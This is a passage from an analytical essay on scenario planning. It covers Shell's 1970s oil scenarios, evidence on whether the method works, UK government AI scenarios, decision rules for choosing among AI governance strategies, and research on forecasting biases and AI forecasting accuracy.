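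Scenario planners have claimed more than this evidence supports. Chermack and colleagues (2026) refer to the "proven advantages" of scenario planning for strategy, learning and decisions, citing Schoemaker's 1993 paper and a 2023 review of reviews. For the claim that scenarios lead to more flexible strategies, they cite work by Phadnis and colleagues, including the freight studies. They also cite a 2025 study by Galang and colleagues in which scenario planning increased systems thinking and trust between participants. Those gains would help a group work together, but they are not evidence that its plans are better. The special issue they introduce contains a review of company reports, an article on intuition, a method for valuing investments and a case study of NASA, but no experiment. Phadnis, one of their co-authors, is more cautious in *Evaluating effects of scenario planning* (2025),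 which argues that researchers have not examined the causal effects of intuitive-logics planning closely enough and could learn from how medicine evaluates treatments.

AI would be a better subject for such a trial than freight because many AI matrices run only to 2030, so results would come within a few years. An association of hospitals could randomly assign half its members to plan their use of AI with a scenario matrix, and the other half to spend the same time on an ordinary planning discussion. If it had done this early in 2025, it would already know which group was more likely to have a backup when an order took Anthropic's two best models off the market in June 2026.

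## What does the record of companies and governments show?

Because no experiment has shown that scenarios lead to better outcomes, defenders of the method often point to real cases. The most famous case is Shell's. In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, and the price of oil soon quadrupled. Shell's planners had described a crisis like this to the company's top managers a year earlier.

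### What Shell's planners told its managers

The planners' first set, from 1971, had four scenarios: business as usual, a tripling of the tax that oil-producing governments took, slow economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. According to Wack, top managers could not use them. The managers were used to risk and regularly decided whether to spend $5 million or $50 million on exploration, but they had geologists' theories and comparisons to help them judge a drilling project. The scenarios gave them only the uncertainties, without similar help in judging them.

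The planners then studied what each oil producer would want. Iran would soon be pumping oil faster than the industry found it there, so it would gain more from higher prices than from higher output. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend. The planners sorted the exporters in a 2x2 matrix by the size of their reserves and their ability to spend the income. The most useful result was that no country scored high on both, so none had both the oil and the motive to meet the demand that the industry expected.

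In September 1972 the planners showed top managers six scenarios in two families.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| A1 | Oil supply falls short around 1975, and private companies deal with it |
| A2 | The same shortage, but governments step in |
| A3 | The same shortage, and nobody solves it |
| B1 | About ten years of low growth keep demand within supply |
| B2 | Producers and consumers compromise, and the world muddles through |
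| B3 | Three "miracles" keep cheap oil flowing |

The planners wrote the B scenarios mainly to show managers how much would have to go right for business as usual to continue. In B3, for example, the industry had to find enough new oil in every major region at once. Shell's explorers put the chance at 30% for each region. If there were five regions with independent chances, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. Producers also had to be willing to drain their reserves for money they did not need, and no war or accident could interrupt supply.

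The presentation persuaded top managers to extend scenario planning through the company and to warn governments. But Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. In 1973 his team therefore treated the disruption as the expected future and moved the optimistic assumptions into two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or 15 years late. Managers could use these to work out how much Shell would lose by preparing too early.

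### What former staff and historians dispute

Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), two of whom worked for Shell, write in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* that Shell anticipated the price shock and gained a competitive advantage. Shell's own history (2013) credits the 1973 scenarios with billions of dollars in gains from refineries and installations that the company sold or decided not to replace. Other former staff doubt parts of this story.

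Shell's January 1973 scenarios underestimated how far the oil price would rise. According to Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, their highest price was $6.15 a barrel. Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, had privately guessed $10 to $12, which turned out to be about right. The scenarios still went well beyond a Shell study from two years earlier, which had not gone above $2.75 for 1975.

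Sources also disagree about when Shell began using the term "the rapids." Wack wrote that Shell companies already knew it when the crisis came, but Jefferson dates it to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo, and Cornelius and colleagues also date it to 1974. Planners may have used the term in talks before it appeared in print, but the claim that a shared vocabulary helped Shell through the first shock looks doubtful.

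Shell was not alone in expecting trouble. *Ghost in a Shell* reports that a BP study from about 1967 predicted that OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, would restrict supply. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, notes that other companies also warned governments of shortages. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario work. In *Living in the Futures*, they report finding "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than its rivals.

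Historians disagree about whether the scenarios affected Shell's strategy at all. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, calls a direct link to better strategy or profits "questionable" and traces much of the legend of the scenarios' success to business journalists and publishers in the late 1980s and 1990s. Turnbull largely welcomes this account but found from Wack's papers that Wack's work did influence the company. Both could be right, since scenarios can change what a company does without making it more profitable.

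One investment influenced by the scenarios lost Shell money. One of the 1971 scenarios had coal and nuclear power growing at oil's expense, and in 1973 Shell bought half of General Atomics, a company with a new type of gas-cooled reactor. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and its partner bought it out. Jimmy Davidson, then head of planning, later recalled that the scenario team's work had "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear energy. Any estimate of what the scenarios earned Shell should subtract this loss. It should also count only the refinery gains that came from acting earlier than Shell otherwise would have, because every oil company had reason to cut back once demand slowed.

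Outsiders have trouble settling these questions because insiders shaped much of the evidence. Former members of the scenario team donated the founding collection of the Oxford archive that historians use, and historians paid by Shell wrote the official company history. The planners' confidential 1988 report on greenhouse gases is missing from the archive.

Shell's record is also weak evidence about scenario matrices in particular. Wilkinson and Kupers report that two-axis matrices were "never core to the Shell practice", and that people associate them with Shell because of Peter Schwartz's later work as a consultant.

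### One scenario in four

The courier company UPS followed the textbook method more closely, because its senior managers considered four scenarios when they set its strategy. One of these, "Brave New World", described a deregulated, globalised market very different from the one UPS worked in. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016), in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, report that the managers decided to invest in shops because of this scenario. In 2001 UPS bought Mail Boxes Etc., which gave it more than 3,500 retail locations in the US.

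The case shows that a scenario can affect a large decision. It doesn't show that UPS wouldn't have bought the shops without the scenario, or that the purchase paid off. If the shops made sense only in "Brave New World", the purchase was a bet on one quadrant. Scenario planners usually promise help with finding robust strategies, and judging whether this one was robust would require knowing how the shops would have done in the other three quadrants.

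Phadnis and colleagues also mention a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers had considered scenarios in which they could not depend on Enron for growth, and had reduced that dependence before Enron collapsed in 2001. This case is more convincing because the managers had prepared for the kind of danger they then faced. But even without scenarios, a careful risk officer might have objected to relying on a single sponsor.

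Phadnis and colleagues call such examples anecdotal. One problem is that people are more likely to report successes than failures. Suppose 400 companies each make a large acquisition, half of them after planning with scenarios, and a quarter of the acquisitions succeed in each group. The scenarios made no difference, but 50 companies can now tell a success story about them, while the 150 scenario users whose acquisitions failed have little reason to mention their planning method. With four contrasting futures, it is also easy to find one that fits whatever the company went on to do.

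### Comparing many companies

Comparing many companies would avoid relying on successful companies' accounts of themselves. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies by René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz, which found that formal foresight work adds value by improving a company's ability to notice change, interpret and respond to it, influence others, and learn. These benefits are abilities rather than profits, and because the survey covered strategic foresight in general, its results don't distinguish scenarios from other ways of studying the future. The method's popularity is even weaker evidence that it works. In a survey by the consultancy Bain, 65% of companies expected to use scenario planning in 2011, but companies also adopt methods because their competitors have.

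Even a study that found higher profits among scenario users would face the problem of reverse causality, which here means that success may lead to scenario planning instead of the other way round. A profitable company can afford a planning team, and a struggling one may close it. Suppose scenarios have no effect on profits, and that these made-up figures describe 200 companies:

| | Number of companies | Return on capital | Plan with scenarios | Do not |
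|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong companies** | 100 | 15% | 60 | 40 |
| **Weak companies** | 100 | 5% | 20 | 80 |

The 80 scenario users earn an average of (60 × 15% + 20 × 5%) ÷ 80 = 12.5%, and the other 120 earn (40 × 15% + 80 × 5%) ÷ 120 = 8.3%. Scenario planning seems to add about four percentage points, although in this example it has no effect on earnings.

Researchers can reduce this problem by recording each company's profits before it starts using scenarios and then following it for several years. Some of the problem would remain, because a new chief executive might set up a scenario team and sell off a failing division in the same year, and the team would get some of the credit for any rise in profits that came from the sale.

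Shell's history shows that a company's overall results are a poor measure of its planning. Shell produced 10% of the world's oil and gas before the crises of the 1970s and less than 2% by 2013. Its share fell because producing countries were taking control of their own oil, which better planning could not have stopped, so the decline does not show that its scenarios failed.

### Governments that were warned, and governments that warn themselves

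The British government heard Shell's warnings before the oil crisis. In late 1971 Shell's chairman discussed some of the early scenario work with the prime minister, Edward Heath, and in October 1973 Wack and his colleagues toured the governments of oil-importing countries. The embargo began later that month. By then, Wack's team had concluded that governments would react only after the fact.

Turnbull argues from government archives that Shell's scenarios did shape Heath's response to the crisis, partly through oil-company staff who had moved into government or were on loan to it. They brought the idea of saving energy. In the short term the state would intervene to show that Britain could manage without more and more oil, and in the long term a freer market would encourage people to use less. The proposals caused confusion, and Heath lost office in 1974 during a miners' strike. The long-term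 idea later became one argument for privatising Britain's energy industries.

This is good evidence that scenarios can influence a government, but it does not show that the government benefited. Shell had its own reasons for the advice. Its planners feared that a shortage would push governments towards extreme measures, and thought nationalisation would be less likely if customers used less oil. A government that reads scenarios written by AI companies today has the same problem, because a company can describe a danger accurately and still recommend the response that suits it best.

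Britain's Government Office for Science published its own five AI scenarios in July 2026. Its head, the chief scientific adviser Angela McLean, wants departments to use them as a "shared baseline", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The guidance asks each team how it would meet its objectives in every scenario, where its plan would fail, and what to monitor to see which scenario is emerging. It also asks whether the team's own proposal makes some scenarios more likely, which ordinary stress tests leave out.

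McLean hopes a shared baseline will make long-term planning more consistent across government. That would be useful if, for example, the health and labour ministries assume very different rates of progress in AI. But if all departments use the same five scenarios, they will also share any errors and omissions in them.

The set updates one from 2023, so the government has had three years to learn what the first set changed. McLean's reasons for the update are faster progress in AI, more investment and adoption, and a new geopolitical landscape. These are good reasons, but none of them is a lesson from how departments used the earlier set.

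It is too early to judge the outcomes of policies tested in 2026, but a government can already count how many departments ran a test and how many changed a plan as a result, and record what they changed. Wack's "no more than a third" is a rough estimate of this kind, from which he concluded that a well-received presentation had mostly failed. A government could get a more reliable figure by asking each team to write down its plan before and after the exercise. In a few years, auditors could check whether the changes had helped.

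### Why scenarios go unused

The most common failure in Shell's record is that managers could not connect the scenarios to their decisions. In the 1980s, top managers largely ignored the scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers report two explanations: the planners had not listened to managers' concerns, and they wrote too much about the world and too little about energy and Shell.

From 1988, Shell's planners interviewed managers before writing anything. One head of the team, Joseph Jaworski, spent six months on more than 100 interviews of three or four hours each. After that, the company's leaders rarely dismissed scenarios as irrelevant, though they sometimes asked for rewrites. But managers who help choose the subject and then ask for changes may end up with scenarios they already find comfortable.

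Wilkinson and Kupers think scenarios created direct business value at Shell when planners wrote them for a particular project, country or investment, but that the global sets did so "only indirectly". In a small example from 1975, Shell's chemicals planners were considering a major expansion because orders had recovered. Jefferson recalls using the medium-term scenarios to help persuade them that customers were only rebuilding their stocks. This is Jefferson's own account of a success, but it identifies the decision, the people who had to make it, and the assumption that changed. National AI scenarios are more like Shell's global sets than the scenarios Jefferson used, so a department would probably need to write its own version around a decision it faces.

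Managers may also read a set of scenarios and still plan for the future they already expected. By the mid-1970s Shell usually produced three scenarios, and managers were tempted to treat the middle one as the best guess. From 1989 the planners usually wrote only two. A matrix with four quadrants has no middle, but managers can still pick the quadrant that looks most like the present. For example, a company that already uses AI to assist its staff could plan for the Co-Pilot Economy in the World Economic Forum's matrix of AI and jobs, and treat the other three scenarios as warnings.

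Wack's advice makes this more likely. He thought every set needed a surprise-free scenario, because managers who did not recognise their own outlook in any scenario would feel threatened and reject the exercise. But when his team gave managers an optimistic family of scenarios in 1972, most of the company carried on as before. The 1973 set kept the familiar future but labelled it an illusion. That worked for Shell partly because the planners were confident that the disruption was coming, but few people planning for transformative AI could honestly call the familiar future an illusion.

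### Is the conversation worth more than the document?

Many practitioners would say that these failures come from expecting too much of the written scenarios. Ted Newland, who started Shell's scenario work, thought its greatest value was a culture in which anyone could question a decision and "Because I'm the boss" was not an acceptable answer. When oil prices rose and colleagues congratulated the planners on getting it right, one planner replied that they were the managers' "personal trainers", not forecasters.

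This argument has some merit, since Shell's 1972 scenarios were roughly right about the oil crisis and most of the company still didn't act on them. But the argument also makes the method hard to fault, because planners can claim foresight if a scenario comes true and say the conversation was valuable if none does.

There is only weak evidence that the conversation made Shell quicker to notice change. Wilkinson and Kupers cite Keetie Sluyterman, a historian who co-wrote the company's official history and thought Shell was perhaps faster than other companies to notice developments such as climate change and the rise of China. But Cornelius and colleagues say Shell's scenarios underestimated the importance of China's rise.

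A planner's results can be measured. If scenario planning helps mainly through the conversation, people who took part should cope better with surprises than people who only read the report, including surprises that were in none of the scenarios.

The British government could cheaply test whether scenario workshops prepare teams better than the scenario document alone. It cannot run workshops for every team at once, so it could choose at random which teams go first and send the others only the document. As in any trial of scenarios, a third group should spend the same number of hours discussing AI without using scenarios. Six months later, all three groups could face the same drill, such as the overnight loss of the AI system that handles their casework. Assessors who did not know which group each team was in would score how quickly it found a workable fallback and how good the fallback was.

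The workshops would need several different leaders, because a single gifted speaker could make any method look good. Fosbrook thinks much of Wack's reputation rests on the charisma that business writers attributed to him, and Jefferson, who was sceptical of some of Wack's ideas, calls his presentational skills "formidable". The workshops should also be repeated, because Phadnis and colleagues studied only a single use of scenarios and did not examine whether regular practice improves long-term decisions.

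For the freight studies, the researchers held a symposium for a few dozen managers, drafted 12 short scenarios, surveyed people across the industry, and then produced the four finished stories with brochures and videos. If the discussion provides most of the benefit, a government could skip much of that work and spend the money on holding the discussion more often.

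## Can a plan be chosen without saying how likely each quadrant is?

A team that tests its plans in four quadrants usually finds that no plan does best in all of them, so it has to decide whether a good result in one quadrant makes up for a bad result in another. Most people would start by asking how likely each quadrant is, but many scenario planners refuse to say.

### Why planners refuse, and what critics reply

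Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces the refusal to assign probabilities to scenarios back to Kahn and Wack. Kahn meant his scenarios of nuclear war as hypothetical stories, so he saw no need for probabilities. Wack wanted Shell's managers to stop depending on statistical forecasts, and a former colleague remembered him saying that probability analysis "is an enemy to thinking".

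Their successors mainly worry that numbers will lead planners to focus on the expected future again. If a planner labels one scenario "60% likely", managers will probably plan for that one and skim the rest, although the least likely scenario may contain the biggest threat. Numbers also look more precise than the judgement behind them. And a team can usually agree that a story is plausible but rarely agrees on its probability, so arguing over numbers may damage the team spirit that the exercise was supposed to build.

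A more technical objection is that probabilities have to add up to 100% across a complete list of outcomes, and Shell's planners thought nobody could write such a list for the distant future. Some risk analysts complete the list by adding an outcome called "other". But nobody can say how a plan would do in a future that nobody has thought of, so the "other" column in the stress test stays empty.

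Millett has worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with probabilities, and disagrees with refusing to assign them. In Millett's experience, teams that promise to treat all their scenarios equally drift towards the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect the company's culture and wishes. Assigning probabilities forces people to explain their reasoning, which colleagues can then criticise. Millett managed the development of software for calculating scenario probabilities and so is not a neutral source, but the complaint matches what happened at Shell, where most managers kept planning for the future they already expected.

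The critics also argue that, however teams behave, anyone who picks a plan acts as if they had weighted the scenarios. In the earlier example of the hospital and its AI supplier, the ten-year contract saved more on average only if the supplier had at least a 73% chance of staying ahead. A manager who signs it is betting that the chance is roughly that high, even if nobody mentioned a number.

Planners in the intuitive-logics school might answer that they judge whether scenarios are plausible rather than probable, but it is not clear that people distinguish the two. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, ran a simulated scenario exercise about either new waves of coronavirus or the UK housing market. Participants gave extreme values for the two ends of an axis, such as the lowest and highest number of deaths. Some were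 asked for values that were extreme yet still probable, some for values that were extreme yet still plausible, and some for surprising values. The "probable" and "plausible" groups gave similar values, and a follow-up analysis showed that participants took the two words to mean much the same. The "surprising" group gave more extreme values.

A group that has banned probabilities may still be using them when it decides how far apart to put the ends of its axes, which is a problem for people who refuse to use them. Asking for surprising values is an easy way to widen the axes, but this helps only if the narrower range would have missed something.

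Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, seeks a firmer basis for the method in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle. In Shackle's theory, people rate each outcome by how surprised they would be if it happened. The ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the list of outcomes can be incomplete. But if a planner would be equally unsurprised by two quadrants, and a different plan does well in each, the planner still needs some way to choose.

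Planners can resolve part of the dispute by saying what their scenarios are for. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) separates scenarios that encourage planners to think more widely about the future from scenarios that support a specific decision. I expect Wack's side to be mostly right about scenarios meant to widen thinking.

 

A team can write four scenarios to find risks it had overlooked without estimating how likely each one is, but a ministry that has to choose one of three programmes to fund also needs to consider likelihood. Ramírez and Selin (2014) also want planners to combine plausibility and probability, though their paper, *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, is conceptual and they call its findings tentative.

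### Three strategies for an unknown world

AI governance has a good example of a decision that planners can't avoid. SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, a piece for the research group Convergence Analysis, compare three broad strategies for handling transformative AI:

- Under cooperative development, several companies and countries keep building AI, with regulation and some international agreement. They use the most trustworthy systems to strengthen defences, for example against cyberattacks and engineered viruses, before dangerous systems spread.
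- Under strategic advantage, one country or a small alliance tries to build advanced AI first and keep its lead. It builds huge computing centres and may use export controls against its rivals.
- Under a global moratorium, governments jointly halt or greatly slow AI development beyond a certain level, by limiting computing power, until they have reliable safeguards.

Which plan is best depends mainly on two unknowns. The first is how hard alignment is, meaning getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. SammyDMartin and colleagues rate this difficulty on a ten-point scale. At levels 1 to 3, today's techniques are enough. At levels 4 to 7, experimental techniques would work. At levels 8 to 10, developers need fundamentally new approaches or the problem has no solution. The second unknown is the timeline, or how long it will be until transformative AI arrives. They call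 a timeline of less than five years short and one of more than 20 years long.

In their heat map of these two axes, cooperation does best if alignment is fairly easy and there is plenty of time. Strategic advantage becomes a stronger option on shorter timelines, because rivals have more reason to race and defences have less time to spread. If alignment is very hard, a moratorium is the only workable strategy unless the timeline is long.

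The map shows which strategy is best in each part of it, but nobody knows which part the world is in. SammyDMartin and colleagues also assume that the reader has no other reason to prefer one strategy and that governments could in principle carry out all three. They think cooperation would be the easiest to get adopted and a moratorium the hardest. For people who remain unsure, they suggest that cooperation may be the prudent default, because it is easier to switch away from than the other two.

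A reader of the analysis objected that this understates the case for a moratorium. The reader argued that misaligned AI would cause a far larger loss than a moratorium would, so cooperation is the better choice only if alignment is almost certainly easy. The reader made an exception for a moratorium that might permanently prevent anyone from building friendly AI.

The reply granted much of this. The map's recommendations depend on knowing the timeline and the difficulty, and with a full set of probabilities the moratorium would probably do better than the map suggests. But a half-successful moratorium could be the worst outcome, because it might slow down careful developers and let reckless ones take the lead.

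### Three winners from one table

Some invented numbers show how much the choice depends on what a planner does about probabilities. Suppose each cell scores how well the world turns out, with higher being better, and "long" means about ten years. (With much longer timelines, the analysis would favour cooperation even if alignment is hard.)

| | Long timeline, easy alignment | Short timeline, easy alignment | Long timeline, hard alignment | Short timeline, hard alignment |
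|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative development** | 90 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| **Strategic advantage** | 70 | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| **Global moratorium** | 50 | 45 | 60 | 40 |

No strategy wins in every column. A planner who refuses to estimate probabilities can still use one of several decision rules.

The simplest rule is to treat the four worlds as equally likely and compare average scores. Another is to pick the strategy whose worst result is least bad. A third uses regret, the gap between a strategy's score in a world and the best score available there. In the world with a short timeline and hard alignment, for example, cooperation scores 10 and the best strategy, the moratorium, scores 40, so cooperation's regret is 30. The planner picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest.

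Unlike the other rows, the last row of the next table assigns a probability to each quadrant. The probabilities are 15%, 60%, 10% and 15%, in the order of the columns above, and they represent the view of someone who expects transformative AI soon and thinks alignment will probably be easy.

| Rule | Cooperation | Advantage | Moratorium | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 50 | 43.75 | 48.75 | Cooperation |
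| Worst result | 10 | 5 | 40 | Moratorium |
| Largest regret (smaller is better) | 30 | 40 | 40 | Cooperation |
| Average with weights of 15, 60, 10 and 15% | 55 | 61.25 | 46.5 | Advantage |

Each strategy is best under at least one decision rule, so a planner who doesn't assign probabilities still makes a judgement by choosing a rule. That choice determines the strategy, as the probabilities otherwise would have.

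Equal weighting also depends on how the planner divides up the future. Suppose the team splits the world with a short timeline and hard alignment into two, one where the disaster is sudden and one where it is gradual, and each plan scores the same in both. There are now five worlds, and the equally weighted averages become 42 for cooperation, 36 for advantage and 47 for the moratorium. The moratorium now has the highest average, although the team has learned nothing new about AI. Millett reports that many planners tell managers to consider all scenarios equally likely. Those planners are assigning probabilities, which are determined by the number of scenarios.

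The choice under the regret rule can change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose an official proposes shutting down every large data centre tomorrow, which scores 55 if the timeline is short and alignment is hard but zero otherwise. The proposal's largest regret is 90, so it is not chosen. But it raises the best available score in that world from 40 to 55, which raises cooperation's largest regret from 30 to 45. The moratorium's largest regret stays at 40, so the rule now favours the moratorium over cooperation.

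The worst-result rule uses only one cell per strategy, so the moratorium would win even if the chance of hard alignment were one in a million. But it would lose if the team accepted the point about half-successful moratoriums and lowered the moratorium's score in the worst world from 40 to zero, because cooperation's worst result would then be the highest, at 10.

These rules let a planner choose without weighting the quadrants, so critics overstate their case when they claim that every planner has secretly weighted them. A planner who picks the moratorium because its worst result is the least bad may never have thought about likelihood. Still, some set of weights would justify almost any sensible choice. The exceptions are plans that another plan, or a mixture of other plans, beats in every quadrant. A team can then usefully ask whether any of its members believes the weights that would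 justify its choice.

### How likely would hard alignment have to be?

A team can work out those weights without first agreeing on a probability. Suppose long and short timelines are equally likely, whether alignment is easy or hard. Cooperation then averages 75 if alignment is easy and 25 if it is hard, while the moratorium averages 47.5 and 50. If p is the chance that alignment is hard:

- Cooperation scores 75(1 − p) + 25p = 75 − 50p.
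- The moratorium scores 47.5(1 − p) + 50p = 47.5 + 2.5p.
- The two are equal when 27.5 = 52.5p, so p is about 52%.

Strategic advantage also averages 75 if alignment is easy but only 12.5 if it is hard, so it never beats cooperation here.

With these scores, a modest chance of hard alignment is not enough to justify a moratorium. But the reader who objected would say that 25 is an absurdly generous score for a world in which misaligned AI escapes control. If cooperation instead averages −500 in the hard worlds, its overall score becomes 75 − 575p, and the moratorium scores higher once p passes 27.5 ÷ 577.5, or about 5%. (This assumes that strategic advantage would go at least as badly.) Someone who puts the chance of hard alignment at 20% should choose cooperation with the first set of scores and the moratorium with the second. Two people can therefore agree about the probabilities and still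 disagree about the plan because one of them thinks the disaster would be much worse.

The reply about failed moratoriums fits into the same calculation. Suppose a moratorium holds only half the time, and that in hard worlds a failed one ends as badly as cooperation, at −500. The switch point then rises from about 5% to about 9%. If the moratorium holds one time in ten, the switch point is 33%. If a failed moratorium is worse than cooperation, say −600 because reckless developers have taken the lead, a moratorium with a one-in-ten chance of holding isn't worth trying even if alignment is certain to be hard. So the disagreement between the reader and SammyDMartin and colleagues depends largely on whether governments could make a moratorium hold, and how much damage a failed attempt would do.

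The timeline axis has a switch point too. With the original scores and a 25% chance of hard alignment on either timeline, strategic advantage overtakes cooperation once the chance of a short timeline passes about 59%.

Switch points address part of Wack's worry, since they keep every quadrant in the calculation and no scenario gets a label that could lead managers to ignore the others. They also show when a disagreement matters. If a team's estimates of the chance that alignment is hard run from 10% to 80% and the switch point is 5%, everyone should favour the same plan. If the switch point is 52%, the estimates fall on both sides of it, so the disagreement affects which plan to choose. But switch points depend on the scores given to outcomes. Nobody knows whether a catastrophe should score −500 or −50,000 on a scale where a good outcome scores 90, and planners who distrust invented probabilities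 have just as much reason to distrust these scores.

### What stories do to probabilities

The evidence suggests that just after writing vivid scenarios is a bad time for a team to estimate probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He also had some of the experts do scenario exercises on whether Canada would break up and on the future of Japan's economy.

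For the Canadian question, the experts first gave probabilities for a few broad outcomes, and these added up to 100%, as they should. Then they considered more specific paths, which combined separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of bitterness. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the probabilities now added up to 158% on average. According to Econlib's account of Tetlock's book, the exercise also led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen, which made them less accurate as well as less consistent.

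The experts who suffered most were the ones who usually forecast best, whom Tetlock called foxes. Foxes draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, while hedgehogs fit everything into one big theory. The foxes' probabilities added up to 209%, and foxes who specialised in the subject were the most prone to the error. Hedgehogs mostly dismissed scenarios that didn't suit their theory, as Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes, and their accuracy did not change. When the foxes had to make their numbers add up to 100% again, they did not return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

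In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, LeCompte reports that the effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stay the same, and that it worsened as the scenarios became more detailed. LeCompte also describes the evidence on accuracy as limited. The exercises covered two subjects, and the experts were not drawing a scenario matrix. Still, a matrix about transformative AI consists mostly of detailed stories about change, and open-minded people are the ones a planner would most want to take part.

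One cause of the inflated totals is that people find an event more likely when someone breaks it into parts. *Support Theory* (1994), a psychology paper, reports experiments that confirm this. In a later study, 32 men with experience of planning searches estimated the probability that a fictional missing person was outside the search area. Those who first went through five ways the person could have left the area gave higher estimates.

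The other cause is the conjunction fallacy, which Schoemaker used to explain why his students widened their ranges. People are especially prone to it when one event in a story seems to cause another. In April 1982, psychologists asked 245 Canadian undergraduates about the coming year. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and typically answered 2.2%. Others estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood, and typically answered 3.1%, even though an earthquake is only one of many possible causes.

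Professional analysts, who made up most of the participants at a forecasting conference in Istanbul that July, did no better. One group put the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations at 0.47%.

The psychologists think this happens because people find it easier to judge how likely a flood would be after an earthquake than how likely it is that both will happen. The answer to the easier question is higher, and people don't adjust it down far enough. A good scenario encourages the same mistake because its writer tries to make each step follow naturally from the one before. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step plausible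 may think the whole story's chance is close to 80%.

An error of this kind could easily change the choice between the three AI strategies. Suppose a team starts with a 40% chance that alignment is hard and a 60% chance that it is easy. It then writes three detailed stories about how alignment could fail and judges them 30%, 25% and 15% likely. These add up to 70%, and adding the 60% for easy alignment gives 130%. The team scales everything down so that the total is 100%, which puts hard alignment at 70 ÷ 130, or about 54%. That is above the 52% switch point, so with the original scores the team moves from cooperation to a moratorium, even though its probabilities now add up correctly.

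Wack's side can fairly take this as a reason not to assign probabilities to finished scenarios. But people who leave out the probabilities can still let a vivid scenario sway their choice of plan, and they won't see a total of 130% showing that something is wrong.

The wording of the question makes a large difference. In another experiment, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second, which is impossible. That share fell to 25% when students were asked how many of 100 men fit each description, and to 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55.

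Nobody in these experiments was choosing a plan from a matrix, so applying the results here takes some inference. A sensible approach would be for each team member to write down, before anyone drafts a story, in how many of 100 possible worlds alignment is hard, and how many of those also have a short timeline. If the numbers go up after the stories are finished, anyone who wants to use the higher numbers should have to point to a fact in the stories that the team didn't know before.

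## Does probabilistic forecasting serve planners better?

A team that estimates in how many of 100 possible worlds alignment is hard has nearly made a forecast. Once it adds a date and defines "hard" precisely, others can check the forecast against what happens. Nobody can check a scenario matrix this way, because whatever happens usually looks somewhat like one of the four quadrants. Forecasters can therefore learn from their mistakes in a way that intuitive-logics planners cannot. How much this helps planners depends on how much forecasters have learned about AI so far.

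### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the earlier example, a forecaster told a hospital that its AI supplier had a 90% chance of staying ahead. The forecaster scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the supplier stays ahead and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it falls behind. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

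The hospital can learn little from one score, but suppose the forecaster has given each of 20 suppliers a 90% chance of staying ahead. If 18 did, the average score is 0.09. If only 12 did, it is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 the hospital would have scored by giving every supplier an even chance. The hospital can use this record to judge how far to trust the next 90% forecast. The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by exaggerating to 100%.

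Scores depend on how hard the questions are, since even a perfect forecaster scores badly when the true chances are close to even. In 2023, a critic described as near chance the record on yes-or-no AI questions of Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from thousands of people. Metaculus responded by publishing results for all 64 such questions that had been settled. The crowd's forecasts scored 0.207 on average, and a version that gives more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. Metaculus pointed out that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score worse than 0.207 on any question with a true chance between 30% and 70%.

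Metaculus was defending its own product, but its arithmetic is right. The crowd's skill was also modest, since its forecasts were roughly as informative as those of someone who always says 71% and is right 71% of the time, which gives a Brier score of about 0.206. Its forecasts of quantities, such as a test score on a given date, were much better than a guess that spread the probability evenly.

### How forecasts about AI turned out

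In 2019, Open Philanthropy paid for a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with prize money and 111 questions that looked between six months and more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. Prieto (2023) found in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that the forecasts only narrowly beat chance and were worse than Metaculus's average for questions about quantities.

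Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests, but they overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that these measures can show that AI gets better faster than people expect while its wider effects lag behind. The computing questions, for example, followed a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI.

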